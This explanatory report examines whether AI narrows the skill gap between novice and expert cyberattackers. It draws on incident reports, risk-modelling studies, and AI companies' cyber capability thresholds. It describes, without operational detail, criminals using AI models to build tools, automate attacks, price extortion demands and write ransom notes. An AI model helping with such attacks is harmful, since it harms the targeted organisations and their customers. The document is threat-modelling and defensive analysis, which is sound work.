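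Basic questions are more informative. Cisco Talos describes a Portuguese-speaking operator who knew the usual security testing tools but repeatedly asked how to run AI-written code, and what cookies were. Repeated failures are also informative, since an expert who wanted to get into a system would presumably have succeeded. Carelessness about hiding one's identity may come from inexperience, but it is harder to interpret because technically able people can be careless too.

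An attacker's skill can vary widely by task. One person in the Talos study ran a bulk email operation, and Talos rated them intermediate to advanced at running mail systems but novice to intermediate at writing software. Such people may gain the most from AI, because they already know what they want to build and can tell when it isn't working. A trial that sorted participants by general security knowledge could easily put this person in the wrong group.

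Anthropic tried to grade skill on a larger scale in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Claude graded each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. The grade correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the account's risk score, which covers factors such as intent, the help AI could give and the actual or potential damage. Skill therefore accounted for roughly 8 percent of the variation in risk. Guru and colleagues conclude that the people AI helps most are not necessarily the more skilled ones.

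Cisco Talos reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that an attacker's skill "largely determines" how effectively they can use AI. In its logs, unskilled people produced tools that worked, though not well, and that they could hardly improve, while skilled people built systems that ran whole attacks unattended. If that pattern is general, AI makes both beginners and experts more dangerous and might even widen the gap between them.

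The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because Talos judged the quality of what people built and Anthropic scored the risk of what they were doing. The way accounts get banned may also weaken Anthropic's correlation. If a company notices only users who are obviously skilled or make obviously dangerous requests, unskilled users with mild requests never enter the data. The unskilled users who do are unusually dangerous, which makes skill look less important than it is. Talos studied only people who left their logs exposed, and it gives examples rather than counts, so we can't tell how typical those examples are.

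### What stayed difficult

The firewall attacker failed against well-maintained targets. AWS found notes on repeated attempts that failed because the victims had patched their software or closed the connections that the attack needed. The attacker described one victim's main systems as "well-protected" and generally moved on to easier targets. The attacker had used weak or reused passwords to break into all the firewalls in the campaign, which had no second login check, and exploited no flaw in the devices.

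Attackers often still had difficulty after getting in. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69 percent used AI to develop tools or other capabilities, but only 6.5 percent used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. This pattern resembles the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's trial. The 6.5 percent figure could also be low because many of these people never got into a network, or because Anthropic banned them first.

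The attackers also struggled to keep AI-written tools running. The bulk email system that Cisco Talos studied had faults throughout the recorded period, and the AI spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing damage from its own earlier changes. The owner of the television network needed the AI for every fix, too. Stronger models will probably make fewer such mistakes, so this obstacle seems likely to shrink sooner than the others.

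There is little evidence that the unskilled attackers made money. In the case of the 14 companies, Claude estimated what the stolen data might be worth and suggested ways to profit from it. Help Net Security reports no confirmation in the logs that the attacker did profit, though he could have sold the data somewhere the logs didn't cover. AWS thinks its attacker may have been preparing to use ransomware but reports no ransom. In the Talos study, the clearest proof of income is the surviving payment records of an operation that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. But Talos rated that operator as intermediate, and none of the recovered conversations linked AI to the mining tools.

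This could reflect a real limit. A thief needs either buyers for the stolen data, or a victim who believes the threat and a safe way to collect payment. A coding agent provides none of these, but AI can help with parts of the extortion. In the 17-organisation case, Claude worked out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes.

Unskilled attackers look weakest at covering their tracks, partly because those who do it well are less likely to be discovered. The firewall attacker left everything on an open server, and the attacker of the 14 companies gave away his name. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its digest came to light through the attackers' mistakes or through monitoring by AI companies, and none through the victims' own defences. A careful beginner who ran a model on their own computer would escape both kinds of detection, so these cases can't show how many careful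 novices there are.

### Missing comparisons

Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many people tried, and case reports almost never include that number. If ten unskilled attackers succeed in a year, the reports would look the same whether 20 people tried, for a success rate of 50 percent, or 10,000 did, for a rate of 0.1 percent.

The Talos logs are a partial exception because they include failures. The Portuguese-speaking operator had AI try around 1.9 million passwords without finding one that worked. Another operator had a list of 9,180 possible targets, and the recovered files contained data from 54 of them, or one in 170. This may be an undercount, since older results had been stored elsewhere. These rates are also per target, so they show how often an attack worked for one persistent person, but not how many people like that give up without a single success.

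The reports also can't show what the attackers would have done without AI. AWS argues that the campaign it reported would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team, which seems plausible given that it hit 600 devices in under six weeks. But the attacker got in through weak passwords and then relied heavily on free, well-known hacking tools, so a patient novice could probably have broken into some of the same firewalls by hand. AI might mostly have increased the number of victims.

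AI may have changed which crime the ransomware seller committed more than whether they committed one. Anthropic writes that developing such ransomware would once have taken years of training, but someone without that training could have bought ransomware and resold it, or turned to another kind of fraud.

The investigators also have interests. AWS ends its account by recommending several of its security products. Anthropic's reports advertise its vigilance and, less directly, the power of its models, though it also has a reason to play down the harm those models do. These interests don't make the facts wrong, but they could affect which cases the companies publish and how they describe the attacker's skill, because a story about AI turning a beginner into a major criminal gets more attention than one about AI making a mediocre hacker faster.

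Outsiders can sometimes check accounts of real attacks. According to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed Anthropic's November 2025 account of a Chinese espionage campaign because it contained no technical traces they could look for. The later Mexican case was better documented because researchers recovered files from the attacker's servers. But Check Point attributes it to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes it to a small group. Estimates of the attackers' skill deserve some caution if it isn't clear how many people were involved.

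Apparent trends are no more reliable. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year they studied to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

### Real motives, targets and tools

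Despite these faults, the cases cover conditions that no experiment has. The attackers seemed to want money, and they had weeks rather than hours. The Mexican campaign, for example, lasted about two and a half months.

They could also choose whom to attack. The firewall attacker could always try another network, so even someone who would fail all three of RAND's attack chains might do a lot of damage this way. Predicting that damage requires knowing how many organisations are as poorly protected as the easiest target in a trial, which can't be learned from the trial itself. The firewall campaign suggests that there are many.

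Cases also involve newer AI tools than trials do. The attacker of the 14 companies used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both newer than any model in RAND's trial, although OALABS notes that they were already at least a generation behind the best models. By November 2026 criminals had moved on to free programs that run a team of AI agents against a target. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, reports an FBI warning about one of these programs, Artex. Some intruders using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group told Sabin that such attacks generate a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. Even if defenders detect an attack, the thief may have taken the data before they respond.

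These programs will make skill harder to judge. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a campaign studied by Check Point in which Artex agents produced over 400,000 messages across 292 targets. The attacker sent no instructions after the initial setup. In the case of the 14 companies, investigators could read what the attacker had typed. When the attacker types almost nothing, a novice's log may look the same as an expert's.

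## What a narrower skill gap changes in threat models

Most plans for protecting a system depend on how skilled its attackers are. A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they want, how they would do it and what obstacles they face. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, advises AI companies on building threat models in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It recommends stating which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how capable each kind of attacker is, from novices to well-resourced groups that can stay hidden in a network for months.

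Threat models usually rank attackers by capability. One widely cited ranking has five levels of operational capacity, from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A defender asks which attackers are both able and willing to attack. A small accountancy firm may ignore foreign intelligence services, which could break in but have no reason to. A power company can't ignore them, but it may treat hobbyists as a nuisance, because a hobbyist who wanted to cause a blackout wouldn't know how.

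Skill compression weakens the power company's assumption that few people can carry out demanding attacks. But the number of capable attackers depends on how well novices do with AI, not on how far they remain behind experts, so a threat model can go out of date even when a trial shows almost no compression. Suppose that 1,000 experts succeed at some attack 50 percent of the time, with or without AI, and that AI raises the success rate of 100,000 novices from 0.1 to 1 percent. The skill gap only falls from 49.9 to 49 percentage points, but the number of successful attackers rises from 600 to 1,500, and most of them are now novices.

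### Nine attacks in numbers

Most threat models describe risks in words. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on them. They calculate the expected damage from one kind of attack in a year as

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, so the expected harm is $2 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attackers and their chance of success, the expected harm rises to $8 million, because the factors multiply.

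To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting in, gaining more privileges and moving between machines. They include only the essential steps and multiply the chances of succeeding at each one, given success at the step before. They count each step as either a success or a failure, so an attacker who steals half the data gets no partial credit.

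They applied this method to nine scenarios:

| Attacker level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | Same |
| OC2 | Breaking in to sell the access to others | Same |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Same |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small companies |
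| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure sites |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure sites |
| OC5 | Espionage | Government, defence and communications |

The choice of scenarios limits what the model can show about novices. Murray and colleagues left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That is a sensible way to shorten the list, but it assumes novices can't realistically mount such attacks, and a narrower skill gap would weaken that assumption. The researchers also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the share in which it does help isn't representative of cyberattacks in general.

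For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm in a world without useful AI, mostly from statistics covering the previous two or three years. They then estimated it at two levels of AI capability. The lower level was the best AI of October 2025, which could complete 55 percent of the Cybench challenges and 12.5 percent of BountyBench, a set of real weaknesses for which companies had paid rewards. The higher level was a hypothetical AI that could complete the hardest tasks they used from both sets. Models have improved so much since October 2025 that the higher level is probably now the better guide. At both levels, Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities, without safeguards.

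### Nine experts and five simulated ones

No records show how an AI's score on a set of hacking challenges changes the number of ransomware attacks, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate it. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part, and they worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. For each factor and each level of AI capability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again. This method, known as a Delphi study, required 50 such estimates from each person for one scenario alone.

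The experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, and the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure.

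Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for all nine scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional backgrounds and asked for estimates from each. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that people had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI, which makes little sense because that AI could do everything the less capable one could.

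These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The human experts' uncertainty was also very lopsided. When Murray and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from the experts' ranges, a minority of very bad outcomes pulled the average harm above the range containing the middle half of the results. At least three-quarters of the combinations therefore gave a harm below the average. The average alone would make a typical year look much worse than most of the combinations suggest, while the middle range alone would leave out most of the danger.

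Across all nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven and lowered it in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The two decreases are partly a product of the method. The simulated experts thought that AI might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates had. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

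(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the starting estimate puts the most likely number of attackers at 100, with a range of 80 to 1,000. The average is about 247. If a simulated expert keeps 100 as the most likely number but narrows the range to between 80 and 120, the average falls by more than half, to 100.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, and the broad patterns also need care. The study found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. The largest increase from the AI of 2025 was in amateur phishing, and the number of attacks grew most in phishing and in data theft by OC2 attackers, which suggests AI is bringing in more low-skilled attackers. But neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, so the phishing result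 depends on a guess about how skill at hacking challenges relates to skill at writing convincing emails.

The paired scenarios were meant to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger targets. The ransomware scenarios showed little sign of this, because the number of attackers grew for small companies but hardly at all for large ones. The infrastructure results were mixed, because more capable AI drew relatively more attackers to large sites, but successful attacks increased less there than at small ones.

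### The most expensive steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind think the main danger is that AI greatly reduces the time, money or expertise an attacker needs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) propose tracking the price of a basket of attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

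The researchers drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. They then looked for the stages of each attack that take the most resources. The final step is to test how far an AI model reduces the resources those stages need, because making an already easy stage easier changes little.

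Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the work needed for each stage of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts assumed that a Google specialist of average skill would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost. Weaponisation (preparing the malicious code) was a bottleneck in nine attacks and averaged 36 percent of the cost. Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19 percent. Installing the code on the victim's machines averaged only 3 percent.

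These shares give a rough idea of what AI could change. If it made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, the cost of an average attack would fall by 36 percent, and the same budget would pay for about one and a half times as many attacks. Making installation free would save almost nothing. With weaponisation free, reconnaissance would be the largest remaining expense, at about 30 percent of the new total, so attackers and the people testing AI models would face a different bottleneck.

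The dollar figures are less reliable than the shares. The last stage, when attackers carry out their goal, cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it. The experts all worked for one company, and for six of the attacks only one expert made the initial estimate.

A bigger problem for studying the skill gap is that the survey measured how much effort each stage takes a specialist, and a novice's bottlenecks may be at different stages. Installing malicious code without setting off an alarm might take a specialist an afternoon and be impossible for a beginner. AI that helped with that stage would save the specialist very little time but could turn the beginner into an attacker. Researchers would have to watch novices fail, as RAND did in its trial, to find the steps that keep them out.

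### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

AI raises the floor when it lets more people carry out a given level of attack, and raises the ceiling when it lets the best attackers do things nobody could do before. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies based mainly on the European Union's code of practice, counts both as cyber risks, referring to lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and to increasing the impact they can have.

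The skill gap usually narrows because novices become more capable, but a narrower gap doesn't show whether experts are becoming more capable too. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies' frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled ones, although those may be capable of the greatest harm. The Forum also leaves open how to compare help spread over many novices with help that lets one attacker carry out an enormous attack. In the formula that Murray and colleagues use, a thousand successful attacks costing $100,000 each are as bad as one costing $100 million, although a defender would prepare for them very differently.

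More skilled novices mostly means more attacks of familiar kinds, and familiar defences still work against many of them. Even the attacker who got into more than 600 firewalls gave up on well-maintained systems. The priority is therefore to install updates promptly, require a second login check and close unneeded connections everywhere, including at organisations that used to be too obscure to attract a capable attacker. Murray and colleagues point out that more attacks also make defence more expensive, even if the attacks fail, because somebody has to deal with each one.

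Defenders also need new ways to prioritize intruders. Security teams have traditionally judged an attacker partly by how many techniques they use. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that among 832 banned accounts, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored operation that Anthropic considers among the most dangerous it has seen used 30, similar to many medium-risk accounts. Anthropic concludes that a better sign of danger is whether an attacker has built a system in which AI carries out successive stages of an attack with little human input.

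The small difference between 16 and 20 techniques suggests that counting techniques is now a poor way to rank attackers. But AI may not have narrowed that difference. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for attackers without AI, and unskilled attackers with ready-made tools may always have used many techniques.

If AI raises the upper limit of what attackers can do, defenders need different measures. Updates don't fix flaws that the software's maker hasn't found, so defenders have to find those flaws before attackers do, or detect intruders after they get in. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend mapping AI models' strengths onto the stages of an attack, then improving detection where an organisation is weakest. In their tests, a Google model from early 2025 solved 40 percent of tasks about staying hidden but only about 6 percent of those about exploiting weaknesses, so they urged defenders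 and researchers to pay more attention to evasion. Newer models have become far better at exploitation, so evasion may no longer be the stronger skill. The mapping method is still useful, as is their suggestion to judge a defence by how much it adds to an attacker's costs.

### Cyber thresholds at the AI companies

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that specify which model abilities would require stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the cyber thresholds are mostly variations on two ideas. A model crosses the threshold if it greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out whole attacks by itself. The individual definitions follow this pattern less closely than the Forum's summary suggests.

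| Company and level | What the model can do | Skill of the user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None needed |
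| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 (January 2026 wording) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Not stated |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |
| Amazon | Helps find valuable new vulnerabilities and automates exploiting them | Moderate, roughly undergraduate level |
| Microsoft, High | Gives meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium |
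| Microsoft, Critical | Gives meaningful help in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables new strategies against well-defended targets | Low for the first, expert for the second |

OpenAI's two levels describe what the model can do and don't mention novices or experts. The Critical level covers novices indirectly, because anyone who can type a general goal could use a model that needs nothing more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a High model and starting in development for a Critical one. This difference had practical consequences in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet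 meet stricter security requirements.

At the beginning of 2026, Anthropic's policy still described a cyber capability, the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds, and none concerns cyberattacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one covers automating research. The first weapons threshold is an explicit test of help for novices, because it refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Cyber offence appears instead in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with a Californian law and which sorts models into capability tiers.

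Google DeepMind keeps cyber in its main framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 places it under misuse, alongside weapons and harmful manipulation, and covers misaligned AI separately. The January wording in the table bases the threshold on how much harm the model's help would add, so it could apply to novices, experts or both. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these prompt assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but below the critical level.

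The kind of evidence a company needs depends on its definition. Trials with novices are directly relevant to Microsoft's thresholds, trials with people who have some training to Amazon's, and tests of agents working alone to OpenAI's. None of the definitions in the table compares novices with experts, so a measured skill gap isn't directly relevant to any of them. Terms such as "meaningful" help also leave a lot to judgement, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies haven't agreed on how much uplift is significant.

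METR's template offers a more measurable threshold as an example, not a recommendation. A model would reach it by succeeding half of the time on challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours, at no more than the cost of hiring experts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview seems to have passed at least the ability part by May 2026, judging by its results on the UK AI Security Institute's longest tasks. The threshold would therefore already be of little use for telling the newest models apart.

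Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds in general. They argue that a company that measures only what a model can do can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are enough. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that thresholds based on risk would measure the right thing, but considers them hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain. The tenfold disagreement between human and simulated experts supports the Forum's caution. But it doesn't make capability thresholds any better at measuring harm, and a company that doesn't calculate risk still makes the same guesses but doesn't write them down.

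### Motive, money and fear of arrest

All of this assumes that lack of skill holds attackers back. If most people who want to commit cybercrime already can, giving skill to everyone else changes little. Let q be the share of people with a motive to attack who already have the skill. If AI gives the skill to all the others and changes nobody's motives, the number of attackers grows by a factor of 1/q. The number grows by a quarter if q is 80 percent, but could grow a hundredfold if q is 1 percent. Nobody seems to have measured q for any kind of attack.

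A fairly large share of the people motivated to commit simple cybercrimes could probably do so without skill even before chatbots existed, because they could buy ransomware, stolen passwords and ready-made tools. The share is probably much smaller for attacks on power stations or well-defended companies, where money alone didn't buy success so easily. But there may also be few people with a reason to attack those targets.

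Attackers also face a financial limit after the break-in, because they still have to turn what they stole into cash. The risk of arrest probably limits careless beginners most, because they are easier to identify. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts predicted that AI would have a limited effect on how often each attacker strikes, citing the risk of detection by law enforcement and a shortage of infrastructure. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of change in any scenario. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a language model's explanations of its own guesses, but the reasoning is plausible.

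The Frontier Model Forum suggests that the most capable attackers get less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms. They may hold back for both reasons. That would make any skill they gain from AI less dangerous than it looks, at least until a state decides that an attack is worth the consequences.

However, motives can change. If AI raises the chance of success, crime becomes more profitable, and Murray and colleagues expect that to attract more attackers. Lower costs also make it profitable to attack small victims. An attack that takes a week of skilled work has to bring in thousands of dollars, whereas one that an agent completes overnight for $20 can make a profit from a tiny ransom. Fear of arrest may also weaken if beginners come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI can keep them from being traced. A lack of motive probably does keep the number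 of attackers below the number of people capable of attacking, but AI could loosen that limit as well.

### Defenders have AI too

AI also helps defenders. Its uses, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, include finding weaknesses in code, summarising incidents and responding to them quickly. OpenAI wants its strongest models to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic says it wants defenders to have the most powerful tools first. As part of this effort, it has announced that it is extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

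In Murray and colleagues' formula, a defender's improvement can cancel an attacker's. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so halving the chance of success at any one step halves the chance for the whole attack. In the invented example, AI quadrupled the harm by doubling both the number of attackers and their success rate. Defenders who halved the attackers' chances at two steps would bring the harm back to $2 million. Murray and colleagues estimate the rise in successful attacks "in the absence of improvement to defenses", so their estimates are likely to be too high wherever defences improve.

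Defenders also have some lasting advantages. They can examine their own source code, which an attacker often can't, and once they fix a flaw, neither novices nor experts can exploit it. But the fix protects only those who install it. A large bank can run the latest models on its systems every night, while a small clinic may have nobody to read the results, and attackers can choose the clinic. Even if AI helps defenders more than attackers overall, organisations that relied on being too minor to interest a skilled attacker could still end up worse off.
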